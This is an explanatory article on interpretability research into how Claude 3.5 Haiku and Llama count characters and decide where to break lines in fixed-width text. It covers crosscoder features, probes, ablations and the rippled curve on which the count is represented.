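# How language models track line length and decide where to break lines in fixed-width text

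## What must a language model work out to break lines in the right place?

In fixed-width text, no line runs past a set number of characters. Email programs used to break lines this way, and source code, chat logs, court rulings and scans of printed articles are often fixed-width too. A language model (a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it) is trained on a lot of this text. To predict it well, the model has to predict the line breaks as well as the words.

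A person writing by hand can see the edge of the page and start a new line, but a language model receives only a list of whole numbers, with nothing to mark the margin. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025; archival version 2026), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, breaks lines. The task's apparent simplicity is part of its appeal for this kind of research. It has an exact right answer, and a short program can change the input and check what the model does.

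### Counting without a page

The numbers in the list stand for tokens, the pieces into which software cuts a text before the model receives it. A token may be a whole word with the space in front of it, a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark or a newline. Its number is an arbitrary label, so the model can't work out from the numbers for " tin" and " aluminum" that the first has four characters and the second has nine. It has to learn the length of every token in its vocabulary during training. Some tokens have no width, such as the markers in Haiku's vocabulary that only indicate that the next letter should be capitalised. Counting tokens is therefore a poor substitute for counting characters, since ten tokens may fill half a line or overrun it.

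The newline is a token like any other. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and it breaks the line when the newline gets a higher probability than any word.

The study's main example is a short passage about engineers choosing a chemical element, with an implicit limit of 50 characters per line. Its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. Element 13 is aluminum, which takes nine characters with its leading space and would bring the line to 51, so the right prediction is a newline. If the 13 were 50, the element would be tin, which takes four characters with its space and brings the line to 46, so the right prediction would be " tin".

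The two prompts differ only in two digits, so they have the same layout. A model that tracked only the shape of the text could not tell them apart. To decide whether to break the line, a model must first recall a fact of chemistry.

Four quantities go into the decision:

- The *token length* is the number of characters in a token, with the leading space if it has one.
- The *character count* is the number of characters since the last newline, including those of the current token.
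- The *line width* is the largest number of characters a line may hold in the document at hand.
- The *length of the next word* is the awkward one, because that word is not in the text yet and the model has to predict it.

If the character count is *c*, the line width is *k*, and the next word with its space is *n* characters long, the line should break when *c* + *n* > *k*, or equivalently when *n* > *k* − *c*. *k* − *c* is the number of *characters remaining*. In the example it is 50 − 42 = 8, which is enough for " tin" but one too few for " aluminum".

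### Inferring the width

No token states the width, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, each newline supplies two bounds. The finished line fitted, so the width is at least that line's length. The word that opens the following line did not fit, so the width is less than the finished line plus that word and a space. They illustrate their test data with the opening of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters, and a reader who does the arithmetic on that passage can watch the bounds close in:

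| Line ends with | Characters in line | Next word, with space | Widths still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| "our" | 34 | "fathers", 8 | 34 to 41 |
| "continent," | 40 | "a", 2 | 40 or 41 |
| "and" | 39 | "dedicated", 10 | 40 or 41 |
| "all" | 37 | "men", 4 | 40 |

After two lines, only two candidates for the line limit remain. The fourth line determines which is right, because the word "men" was one character too long to fit. How quickly the limit can be found depends partly on luck, since a completely full line or a short word that just fails to fit gives more information than several ordinary lines.

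By the same arithmetic, a newline is a reasonable prediction for the aluminum prompt, but not the only possible one. The first two lines have 49 and 47 characters. The next word after the first line is "the", which would have brought that line to 53 characters, so the width must be between 49 and 52. The second line doesn't narrow that range. The word "aluminum" would fit if the width were 51 or 52, but with a full stop after it, it would fit only at 52. Haiku gives the newline a probability of 0.79.

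Gurnee and colleagues study how Haiku uses the lengths of preceding lines as an approximate guide to the width, and do not claim that it infers the width optimally. The example still works with this approximation, because 51 characters is longer than either earlier line and 46 is shorter than both. They also list complications that they set aside, such as odd cases of punctuation and tokenisation. Another is that if the source document used a proportional font, its true limit was a physical width, which a sufficiently capable model could try to recover by counting pixels instead of characters.

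### Where the skill comes from

Language models learn to break lines during training, without anyone programming the ability in. Training adjusts the network to assign more probability to the token that actually came next, and in a hard-wrapped document that token is a newline about once every dozen words. Training therefore penalizes a model on every line if it can't anticipate these newlines. Gurnee and colleagues call linebreaking "an extremely natural behavior for a pretrained language model" and say that even tiny models can do it, given enough context.

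*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) hinted at this two years earlier. It proposed that language models learn discrete units of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and introduced an automatic method for finding some of them. The method starts from the gradient for each prediction, which records how a small change in each of the model's weights would change its error. If two predictions depend on the same mechanisms inside the network, their gradients should point in similar directions; otherwise, the gradients should have little in common.

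The procedure took a lot of computation, so Michaud and colleagues applied it to the smallest model in Pythia, a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI trained for scientific study. The model has about 70 million parameters, 19 million of them outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. They picked 10,000 tokens from a held-out part of its training corpus and kept only those to which the model gave a probability above 90 percent (an error below 0.1 nats). They also dropped tokens that the model could have predicted by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the same text. Then they computed a gradient for each remaining prediction, measured the angle between every pair of gradients, and used a standard algorithm to cluster the predictions by similarity. One of the clusters consisted of newlines in fixed-width text.

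Gurnee and colleagues describe linebreaking as one of the "top 400" clusters, but 400 was a setting that Michaud and colleagues chose for the algorithm, so the number doesn't indicate how linebreaking ranks among the model's skills. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that many clusters made sense to a human reader but not all did. They also called the assumption that each prediction draws on a single skill probably unrealistic. A very small model was already predicting some of these newlines with high confidence, and it seems to have used shared machinery for them. The clustering could not show how that machinery worked, including whether it counted characters.

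### The test data and Haiku's performance

In real documents, paragraphs end early and lists and headings have their own line breaks, so a researcher cannot always tell why a newline is there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore made their own data by removing every newline from a varied collection of prose and inserting new ones at the last word boundary that kept each line within *k* characters. They did this for 28 widths, from *k* = 15 to *k* = 150 in steps of 5.

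Every newline in this wrapped prose occurs because a line is full, and the researchers know the correct character count and line width at every token. But the text is somewhat artificial, so it doesn't test what the model does when a paragraph ends halfway across the page or when the width changes partway through a document.

Researchers gave Haiku 200 sequences of prose wrapped at widths from 20 to 140 characters, in steps of 20. For each number of lines Haiku had already received, they recorded how much probability it gave to the correct newline and how often the newline was its top prediction. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it was predicting newlines in the correct places with high probability. This is about as fast as one could hope for, because by the arithmetic above, one finished line can leave many possible widths and it often takes a second to narrow them to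 a few.

A model that counts perfectly can still miss a newline because it guesses the next word wrong, so a missed newline is poor evidence of a miscount. Suppose a line has six characters left, the model expects " but", and the next word in the text is " however". The correct token is a newline, since " however" needs eight characters. The model will still predict " but", even if it knows the exact count and line width. It can also predict a newline too early, when it expects a long word and the text has a short one.

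A model can often break lines correctly with a count that is accurate only to within a few characters. If a line has five characters left and the next word needs twelve, a count that is off by three still leads to the right decision. A small error matters only when the word barely fits or barely doesn't. Researchers therefore have to examine the model's internals to learn how precise its count is, or whether it has one at all, because good performance alone doesn't show either.

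### The tools for looking inside

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer keeps one long vector for each token and updates it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this vector the *residual stream*. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector that the model has learned for that vocabulary item. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Researchers can therefore split the stream up to see what each component contributed. The stream also has many dimensions (hundreds in small models, tens of thousands in large ones), so different layers can use different *subspaces*, or smaller sets of directions within it, without interfering with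 each other.

Each layer has two kinds of part. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. *Attention heads* move information between tokens, always from earlier ones to later ones or from a token to itself, and they are the only route by which anything about a previous line can reach the current word. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head does two separable jobs. Its *QK circuit* decides where to look. For a current token with vector *x*ᵢ and an earlier token with vector *x*ⱼ, it computes a score

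*s*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢᵀ *W*_Qᵀ *W*_K *x*ⱼ,

where *W*_Q and *W*_K are matrices that the model has learned. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights *A*ᵢⱼ that add up to one. (Implementations also rescale the scores by a constant, which changes nothing here.) The *OV circuit* decides what to carry over. The head adds

Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *W*_O *W*_V *x*ⱼ

to the current token's stream, a weighted mixture of the vectors it attended to, after a second pair of learned matrices has transformed them. A head at the word "called", for instance, could attend to the previous newline because of its QK circuit and bring back something about the length of the line that ended there because of its OV circuit.

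A raw residual stream is hard to read because models seem to store many more concepts than they have dimensions, with directions that overlap. Researchers call this superposition. A *sparse dictionary* is a second, separately trained network meant to undo this overlap. It learns a large set of directions, called *features*, and rebuilds each vector as a sum of just a few of them. A feature is inactive on most tokens, and when it is active, a person can often name the pattern, such as "this line is about 45 characters long so far". Each feature has an encoder, which measures how strongly the feature is present in a vector, and a decoder, which is the direction the feature contributes to the reconstruction.

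A dictionary usually covers one layer. Information tends to stay in the residual stream once a layer has written it there, so separate dictionaries for each layer learn the same feature repeatedly. To avoid this, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the *crosscoder* in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on several layers at once, so that one feature can represent the same information throughout the network even if its direction changes from layer to layer. The Haiku study used a weakly causal crosscoder, as Lindsey and colleagues call it, with 10 million features. Each feature reads from one layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and all later ones.

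Crosscoders have since drawn criticism. *fmxcoders*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that in standard crosscoders only one or two layers effectively drive each unit on average, although the decoders spread evenly over many. This is a problem for anyone looking for features that several layers build jointly. It probably matters less for the Haiku work, where each feature reads from a single layer by design.

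Researchers can use features to identify which pieces of information are present, but they also need to see how those features lead to a prediction. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *attribution graph* for this purpose, a diagram for one prompt and one prediction. Its nodes are the input tokens, the features active on that prompt, the candidate outputs, and error terms for what the dictionary doesn't capture. An arrow from one feature to another shows whether the first raised or lowered the second. Its strength is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight connecting the two. Full graphs can have millions of arrows, so an algorithm prunes them. With the paper's default settings, it removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains.

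Two weaknesses of the method matter for linebreaking. The graph holds the attention pattern fixed, so it shows what a head carried from one token to another (the OV circuits) but not why the head attended there (the QK circuits). It could therefore easily miss a comparison between the current line and an earlier one. The graph also describes an approximate copy of the network, which may not work exactly as the original does. When Ameisen and colleagues strengthened or weakened features in the real model, the effects mostly agreed with the graph.

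A *probe* is a small statistical model that researchers train to read one quantity from the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues use a linear regression that outputs the character count as a number, and a classifier that chooses a count from 1 to 150 and learns a separate direction for each. A successful probe proves that the residual stream contains the information, but not that the model uses it. A successful linear regression also does not prove that the model stores the count along a straight line.

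*Principal component analysis*, or PCA, helps us examine vectors with too many dimensions to plot. It finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. If a few directions account for nearly all the variation, the vectors lie close to a low-dimensional subspace and we can draw their shape. Gurnee and colleagues typically average the residual stream over all tokens with the same character count, then apply PCA to the resulting vectors, one for each count.

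*Ablation* tests whether the model relies on what the other tools have found. The researcher removes part of the internal state, usually by setting it to zero, and measures how much worse the predictions become. Removing almost any part does some damage, so the researcher compares the result with the effect of removing a random part of the same size. If the part holds the character count, removing it should make the model much worse at predicting newlines but hardly worse at predicting ordinary words. A gentler version swaps one value for another. For example, the researcher subtracts the average vector for a count of 42, adds the average vector for a different count, and checks whether the model breaks the line earlier or later than before.

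Gurnee and colleagues made little progress in an early attempt that used only probes and swaps of this kind, so they turned to an attribution graph of the aluminum prompt, which outlined the computation in three stages. First, features for the lengths of individual tokens feed into features for the current position in the line and features for the width of the previous line. Together, these position and width features then activate features for the distance to the end of the line. Finally, the distance features combine with features for the word the model is about to produce, here "aluminum", and activate features that raise the probability of a newline. These stages closely follow the arithmetic of the task, which is to add up the token lengths, subtract the total from the line width, and compare the result with the length of the next word. But the graph is only a sketch of one prediction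 on one prompt, and it doesn't show how the network represents a number like 42.

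## How does Claude 3.5 Haiku represent the number of characters so far?

The simplest way for a network to store a count would be along a single direction in the residual stream, with each extra character moving the vector slightly further in that direction. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this with a linear regression on Haiku's residual stream after layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0). The regression accounted for 98.5 percent of the variance in the true character counts (R² = 0.985).

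The counts run from 1 to 150, so if every count were equally common, an R² of 0.985 would still leave a typical error of about five characters. Despite the good fit, Haiku's representations of the counts don't lie along a straight line.

### Why a linear readout can work on a curve

A linear regression finds the direction *w* and constant *b* that bring *w*·*x* + *b* as close as possible to the count, where *x* is the token's residual stream vector. It ignores every part of *x* at right angles to *w*, so it can fit well even if the points curve in other directions, as long as they advance steadily along *w*.

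A spiral staircase has this property. Anyone climbing it goes round in circles, but their height is enough to work out how many steps they have climbed. In coordinates, count *c* might sit at

(cos(2π*c*/*T*), sin(2π*c*/*T*), *hc*),

where *T* is the number of characters in one full turn and *h* is the height of a step. A regression that reads the third coordinate and divides it by *h* recovers *c* exactly, and it gives no hint that the other two coordinates exist.

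*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a shape much like this in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The researchers averaged the residual stream at layer 5 for each count from 1 to 150, and three principal components captured 96.8 percent of the variance of those averages. Two of the components rotate as the count increases, completing a turn in about 155 characters, while the third rises almost without interruption. The third component helps explain how a linear probe at the same layer could reach an R² of 0.86. It is also needed to distinguish the start of a long line from its end, because the other two components are almost back where they started after nearly a full turn.

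Gurnee and colleagues began their project with one-dimensional regressions of this kind, and they now count that choice among the reasons why their first attempt went badly. They ended up with four descriptions of the character count, which they regard as four views of the same object:

| Description | What it takes the model's estimate to be | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Ten crosscoder features | The activities of all ten features together | Getting oriented |
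| A six-dimensional subspace | The projection of the token's vector onto the subspace | Interventions |
| A curve inside the subspace | The point on the curve nearest to that projection | Following how the network builds and transforms the count |
| 150 logistic probes | A probability for each count from 1 to 150 | Analysing the QK and OV circuits of individual heads |

Only the features come from a method that used no character counts. For the other three, the researchers had to label every token with its correct count. If all four agree, the shape is less likely to be an artifact of training a probe.

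### Ten features, each for a range of counts

The first evidence came from the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt. Two features active on the last word, "called", seemed to respond to the number of characters in the line so far, one to counts of 35 to 55 and the other to counts of 45 to 65. These ranges are approximate, since the true count there is 42, a little below the second range. To find other such features, Gurnee and colleagues computed the average activity of each crosscoder feature at every character count. They found ten whose activity changed a lot, and smoothly, with the count.

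Each feature becomes active when the line reaches a certain length, peaks, and then fades as the line gets longer. The features' ranges overlap, so two neighbouring features are usually active at once, and sometimes three are. The ranges also widen as the count grows, so features for late positions cover many more characters than features for early ones.

Two broad features together can locate a count much more precisely than either can alone. A feature that covers 20 characters may be active at both 42 and 47, so its activity alone can't distinguish them. Its strength narrows the count to two possibilities, one on each side of its peak, and a second feature can show which is correct. Suppose one feature peaks at 45 and the next at 55. If the first is strong and the second is weak, the count is a little above 45, and if they are equally strong, it is about 50. If the first is at half strength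 and the second is inactive, the count must be below 45.

The same trade-off between neighbours produces a curve. The crosscoder rebuilds the part of the residual stream that depends on the count as

*x̂*(*c*) = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*c*) *d*ᵢ,

where *f*ᵢ(*c*) is the activity of feature *i* at count *c* and *d*ᵢ is its decoder direction. As the line grows, the weight shifts from one decoder to the next, and the sum moves from the first direction towards the second. If one activity fell in a straight line while the other rose in a straight line, the sum would travel along a straight segment. The measured activities follow a pattern closer to a sine wave, so the path between two decoders bends.

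Gurnee and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the residual stream at each token from the ten features alone. For each of 150 character counts, they averaged the rebuilt vectors and compared the result with the average of the real ones. The two sets of averages form closely matching curves, though the rebuilt curve has slight kinks near the features' decoder directions.

Sparse dictionaries are often messier than this. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two tidy ways for a sparse autoencoder, the ordinary kind of sparse dictionary, to represent a curve. It can use a small, fixed group of features that are all active everywhere on the curve, with their strengths serving as coordinates. Or it can "tile" the curve, with each feature covering its own stretch, as the ten Haiku features do. In practice, Bhalla and colleagues mostly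 found a mixture of the two. Some stretches were split among more features than necessary, several redundant features covered others, and the curve was hard to see in any single feature.

The features in Haiku may look neat partly because Gurnee and colleagues searched for smooth profiles, so they would have left out a ragged feature even if it carried some information about the count. The close match between the two curves shows that the ten features are enough to describe the average count, but not that they are the only features involved. The ranges don't seem to be specific to one dictionary, since crosscoders of different sizes learned very similar ones.

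### Place cells and boundary cells

Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten features to place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. As *What do grid cells contribute to place cell firing?* explains, a place cell in a rodent is typically active in a single area of a given environment, called its place field. When a rat runs along a narrow track, different cells fire at different points, so a researcher can work out the rat's position from which cells are firing. In this comparison, the line of text corresponds to the track and the character count to the rat's position. Some vision models represent the orientation of curves in a similar way, with each feature responding to a limited range of angles.

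The widening ranges also have a biological parallel in neurons that respond to number. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes neurons in humans, monkeys and birds that each respond most strongly to a particular number of dots. The higher that number, the wider the range of numbers to which the neuron responds. This fits the Weber–Fechner law, by which people and animals find it harder to tell two quantities apart when both are large. But the dots in those experiments appear all at once, while Haiku has to add up a count over a series of tokens.

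Haiku has features that respond to the number of characters remaining in the line. Gurnee and colleagues liken them to boundary cells, which fire at specific distances from a wall. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* describes two kinds. Classical border cells, first identified in rats in 2008, fire when the animal is close to a boundary, while boundary vector cells fire at a specific distance and in a specific direction from one. Haiku's features are closer to boundary vector cells, except that direction has no equivalent in a line of text, where the only boundary that matters is the one ahead. Haiku also has to infer where the line ends, whereas a rat can see or touch the wall.

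The comparison with place cells doesn't hold in larger spaces. *Ensemble Place Codes in Hippocampus* reports over three times as many place fields in a large box as in a smaller cylinder, because many cells had several fields in the box. When a cell has several fields, its activity alone doesn't show the position. By contrast, each of the ten Haiku features is active over only one range of character counts, even on lines of 150 characters.

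Place cells and features are also different kinds of things. A place cell is a physical cell that an electrode can record, while a feature is a direction that a second network found in Haiku's activity. Gurnee and colleagues say that the analogies are imperfect. The resemblance supports, at most, the claim that brains and language models can both cover a continuous quantity with overlapping ranges. It is not evidence that they compute the quantity in the same way.

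### A curve in six dimensions

The features suggest a curve, which can be drawn using the average vectors. At layer 2 of Haiku, there is one average vector for each of 150 character counts, and six principal components capture 95 percent of the variance among these vectors. Gurnee and colleagues call the space these components span the character count subspace.

The 95 percent figure applies to the averages, not to individual tokens. A token's vector also carries information about its meaning, its grammar and much else, and averaging over thousands of different words removes most of this. The six dimensions therefore capture nearly all of how the average vector changes with the count, but a single token's vector can lie some way off the curve. Todd and colleagues measured this scatter in Llama by fitting an ideal helix to individual tokens with counts between 20 and 150. Within three directions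 chosen for reading the count, the helix accounted for 69 percent of the variance.

Within Haiku's subspace, the 150 averages form a continuous, twisting curve. In the first three components it resembles a helix, and in the next three it twists in a more complicated way, because the network has to keep many counts distinguishable in few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues call the curve a *manifold*, the mathematical term for a shape that looks like ordinary flat space from close up. This one has a single dimension of its own, since one number, the count, is enough to say where on it a point lies. (Bhalla and colleagues, who use the word as well, admit that it is partly a convention and partly a hope.)

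The curve makes it possible to tell a plausible count from an implausible one, which the subspace alone does not. Most points in the six-dimensional space are not near the curve and don't correspond to any count. Gurnee and colleagues take the nearest point on the curve as the model's estimate and the length of the projected vector as its confidence. The geometry gives some reason to use length this way. If the evidence for 30 and 60 were equal and the network stored the average of their two vectors, the result would be shorter than either, because they point in different directions.

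### One probe for each count

The fourth description is the classifier that has a separate weight vector for each count. If *P* is the matrix with these vectors as its rows, the output is

softmax(*Px*),

a list of 150 probabilities that add up to one. Having a direction for every count is useful later on. A researcher can multiply the vectors for 42 and 50 through an attention head's matrices and see how strongly that head would match them.

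After layer 1, the probes have a root mean squared error (an average that gives extra weight to large errors) of five characters. This is consistent with the rough figure from the linear regression and with the wide ranges of the features. It is too coarse for the aluminum prompt, where "aluminum" is one character too long to fit. But probes for higher counts respond to wider ranges of counts, so the error is presumably smaller at 42 characters than at 140. The representation also becomes more precise over the next few layers.

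Six principal components capture 82 percent of the variance of the 150 weight vectors, compared with 95 percent for the average vectors. The two figures need not match. An average vector shows where tokens with a given count tend to lie, while a probe's weight vector is the direction that best separates those tokens from all others. That direction depends partly on what else varies between tokens, so the weight vectors can vary in ways that have little to do with the shape of the curve.

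### Does Haiku use this representation?

All four descriptions could be accurate even if the rest of the network did not use the count. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, changing the count inside the model and looking at the effect on its predictions.

The first was an ablation. They took the top *k* principal components of the average vectors and deleted that part of the residual stream at a single early layer. If *u*₁ to *u*ₖ are the component directions, each of length one, the operation is

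*x*′ = *x* − Σᵢ (*u*ᵢ·*x*) *u*ᵢ.

Deleting the count subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a newline. Deleting a random subspace of the same size served as a comparison.

Deleting a random subspace is a fairly weak control. A few random directions out of thousands usually contain very little of the information the network uses, so deleting them should be harmless almost regardless of what the count subspace does. The contrast between newlines and other tokens is more informative, because general damage would also have affected predictions of ordinary words.

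Gurnee and colleagues caution that researchers can't generally assume a subspace belongs only to the features used to find it, because superposition allows many other features to share the same dimensions. Deleting the subspace would then delete those features too, and researchers might wrongly attribute the effects to the loss of the character count. They think this risk is lower here because the count is "densely active". Features can share dimensions with little interference when each is inactive on most tokens, because they are rarely active together. Every token in a line has a character count, so anything stored in the same dimensions would constantly interfere with it.

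Todd and colleagues repeated the ablation in Llama and measured how many characters separated the model's first predicted line break from the correct position. At a width of 150, deleting the top three components at layer 5 raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Deleting a random three-dimensional subspace made no difference. Replacing the components with their average value, instead of setting them to zero, had much the same effect as deleting them. This suggests that the error wasn't just a side effect of zeroing, which can put a network in a state that it never normally reaches.

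They also deleted a different set of three directions, the ones their probes used to read the count and its rotation. This had little effect at widths up to 150, the range on which they had fitted the probes, so Llama evidently did not need those directions in that range. The error grew at larger widths.

An ablation shows that the subspace matters for newlines, but not that a position on the curve means a particular number to the model. The second experiment, a swap of averages at the end of the aluminum prompt, tests this:

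*a*_patched = *a*_original − *μ*_original + *μ*_*c*.

Here *a* is the token's activation (its vector in the residual stream), *μ*_original is the average vector for the original count, and *μ*_*c* is the average vector for a count *c* that the researchers chose. Subtracting *μ*_original and adding *μ*_*c* keeps the information particular to this token, such as that the word is "called" and that the sentence is about an element. Replacing the whole vector with *μ*_*c* would have erased that information, and the model could no longer have predicted that the next word was "aluminum".

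They made the swap at three adjacent early layers and on the last two tokens, "also" and "called". The attribution graph had shown position features on both words feeding into the prediction, so changing only the last one would have left the model with two counts that contradicted each other. They set the count at "also" six characters below the count at "called". (The real gap is seven with the space, but a difference of one hardly matters at this level of precision.)

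If Haiku uses the count to check whether the next word fits, then whether it breaks the line should depend on *c*. With a width of 50, "aluminum" and its leading space fit after 41 characters but not after 42. A much lower count should therefore make the newline less likely, even though the prompt is the same. Gurnee and colleagues tried a range of values and found that the swap changed whether Haiku broke the line. They ran the experiment with the whole average vectors and again with only the part inside the six-dimensional subspace, and that part was enough to produce the effect.

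This is stronger evidence than the ablation, because we wouldn't expect damage alone to shift the prediction to match the substituted count. But it comes from a single prompt, and the averages could also carry some information about line width. For example, a count of 120 occurs only in text with lines of at least 120 characters, so the average vector for 120 could partly reflect wide lines. The effect is probably small, because Haiku seems to store the line width on the newline tokens, which the swap doesn't change. Still, some character-count features respond differently on wide and narrow lines, so swapping averages can't completely separate the two quantities.

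## Why does the curve of counts ripple?

The character count is a single number, but Haiku represents it on a curve that spans about six dimensions and bends much more than it needs to just to keep the counts in order. Gurnee and colleagues explain this as a compromise. The network should use few dimensions for the count, because each one it occupies is harder to use for anything else. But if the counts sit too close together, later layers can't distinguish them.

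### One direction is too few and 150 are too many

A model could give each count from 1 to 150 its own direction, at right angles to all the others. No count would be confused with another, but this would use 150 dimensions. Every pair of counts would also be equally far apart, so 42 would be no closer to 43 than to 140. That is a drawback for a model whose count is often off by a few characters. If 42 and 43 have similar vectors, a small error in the count changes the input to later layers only slightly.

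At the other extreme, the model could use a single direction *u* and represent count *c* by the vector *cδu*, where *δ* is the gap between neighbouring counts. The gap has to be larger than the noise in the model's estimate, or the model can't tell neighbouring counts apart. But the vector for 150 is 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that such a wide range of lengths causes problems in a transformer.

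Normalisation makes this worse. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before a layer reads it, so a longer vector helps only if it also changes the direction of the whole stream. As the count grows, the stream turns towards *u*, but a straight line can never span more than 180 degrees as seen from the origin. With 150 counts, that is at most 1.2 degrees per count on average, and the turns aren't equal. Suppose, for example, that the rest of the stream is at right angles to *u* and that the count's contribution at 150 is ten times as long as that rest. Going from 1 to 2 then turns the stream by 3.8 degrees, but going from 149 to 150 turns it by only 0.04 degrees.

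A curve avoids the problem because its points can all be the same distance from the origin but in different directions. If 150 counts are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are 2.4 degrees apart. More dimensions allow a longer curve. For example, a vector could go round one circle once, a second circle twice and a third circle three times as the count runs from 1 to 150. With equal radii, this takes six dimensions and puts neighbours 5.2 degrees apart, more than twice the gap on the plain circle, without making the vectors longer. The faster circles produce the ripples, which lengthen the curve and so spread the counts further apart.

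By this argument, a count with a smaller range should need fewer dimensions. Consistent with this, Haiku's count of characters remaining covers a smaller range and occupies a smaller subspace.

### How ringing arises

Gurnee and colleagues compare two counts by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors. As the distance between two counts grows, the similarity falls below zero and then rises above it again. The average vectors, the probe weights and the feature decoders all follow this pattern. Gurnee and colleagues call it *ringing*, the signal-processing term for an oscillation that follows a sharp peak.

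Their explanation starts from the pattern of similarities that a model might ideally have, in which the vector for each count is similar to those for neighbouring counts and at right angles to the rest. This is easy to achieve with as many dimensions as there are counts, but fitting the same pattern into fewer dimensions produces ringing.

A small invented example shows why. Take 12 points on a circle, and suppose that each should have similarity 1 to itself, 0.5 to each of its two neighbours and 0 to the rest. The pattern looks the same from every point, so it is a sum of cosine waves around the circle. The wave with *k* cycles has the weight

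*λ*ₖ = 1 + cos(30°*k*),

which gives 2, 1.87, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.13 and 0 for *k* = 0 to 6. The wave with no cycles is a constant and takes one dimension. The waves with one to five cycles take two dimensions each, one for a cosine and one for a sine.

The five largest components are therefore the constant and the waves with one and two cycles. If we keep only those and rescale so that each point again has similarity 1 to itself, the similarity between points *d* places apart is

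*s*(*d*) = [2 + 3.73 cos(30°*d*) + 3 cos(60°*d*)] / 8.73.

The table compares this with the target and with two other choices.

| Places apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 components | 1 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.02 | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| 5 components | 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 7 components | 1 | 0.63 | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.07 |

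In the full pattern, the fast waves cancel the slow ones everywhere except near the peak. Without the fast waves, the peak is too wide, and the slow waves still make the similarity rise and fall at distances where it should be zero. With three components, the similarity dips but does not rebound. With five it ripples, with seven the ripples are smaller and closer together, and with all the components they disappear.

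The same reasoning works for any number of points on a circle. If the target similarity depends only on the distance between two points, the discrete Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, also finds the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix. These are the independent directions from which the matrix can be rebuilt. Keeping the *k* eigenvectors with the largest weights gives the *k*-dimensional approximation with the smallest squared error over all pairs. Gurnee and colleagues apply this to a circle with more points, keep five dimensions and get similar ringing.

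The waves also determine the shape of the curve. In the 12-point example, the one-cycle wave places the points on a circle. A coordinate from the two-cycle wave rises and falls twice around the circle, which bends it into a saddle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) describes this shape for the months of the year and calls it a "Pringle". Storan, Tolias and Miolane computed vectors for the months from a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia and compared them with the positions the wave calculation predicts. In the first four dimensions, the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels.

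### A simulation with attraction and repulsion

The calculation above finds the best arrangement in one step, whereas a network reaches its arrangement through many small adjustments. To see whether ripples also emerge gradually, Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions. They describe each point as attracting the six nearest points on either side of it in the sequence and repelling the rest. They chose six to match the typical error of their probes. The sequence is closed, so point 100 is next to point 1. The points settle into a rippled curve, and their similarities ring, falling and rising as the distance between points in the sequence grows.

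The curve bends and rings more when the zone of attraction is narrower or the sphere has more dimensions. The effect of adding dimensions must eventually stop, because with enough of them each point could be at right angles to every point outside its zone. The simulation only covers three to eight dimensions, where there isn't enough room for that. As the number of points grows and the zone becomes relatively narrower, the curve approaches one that fills all the available space.

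In three dimensions, the result looks like the seam of a baseball. Earlier researchers had found the same shape in representations of colours, dates and the years of the twentieth century, and Haiku's representations of table rows have it too. But the simulation doesn't always produce this shape, because on an ordinary sphere the curve easily crosses itself and gets stuck in a poor arrangement. Gurnee and colleagues suggest starting with a wide zone and then narrowing it, or finding the arrangement in four dimensions before switching to three.

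The force formula in the paper's appendix doesn't quite match this description. For points *d* places apart within the zone, the attraction is 1 − (*d* − 1)/2, divided by the distance between them on the sphere. This is zero at *d* = 3 and negative from *d* = 4, so as printed, points four to six places apart repel each other. The formula may contain a misprint. If not, the zone of attraction is much narrower than described.

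### How well Haiku fits

Gurnee and colleagues found that Fourier components explain at most 10 percent less variance in Haiku's curve than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible for that number. If the curve were made of pure waves, Fourier components would explain just as much.

A close Fourier fit is only weak evidence that Haiku has found an optimal packing. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's finding that PCA produces wave-like components from almost any data that change smoothly over time or space, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Haiku's average vectors change smoothly with the count, so their principal components would probably look like waves whatever the reason for the curve.

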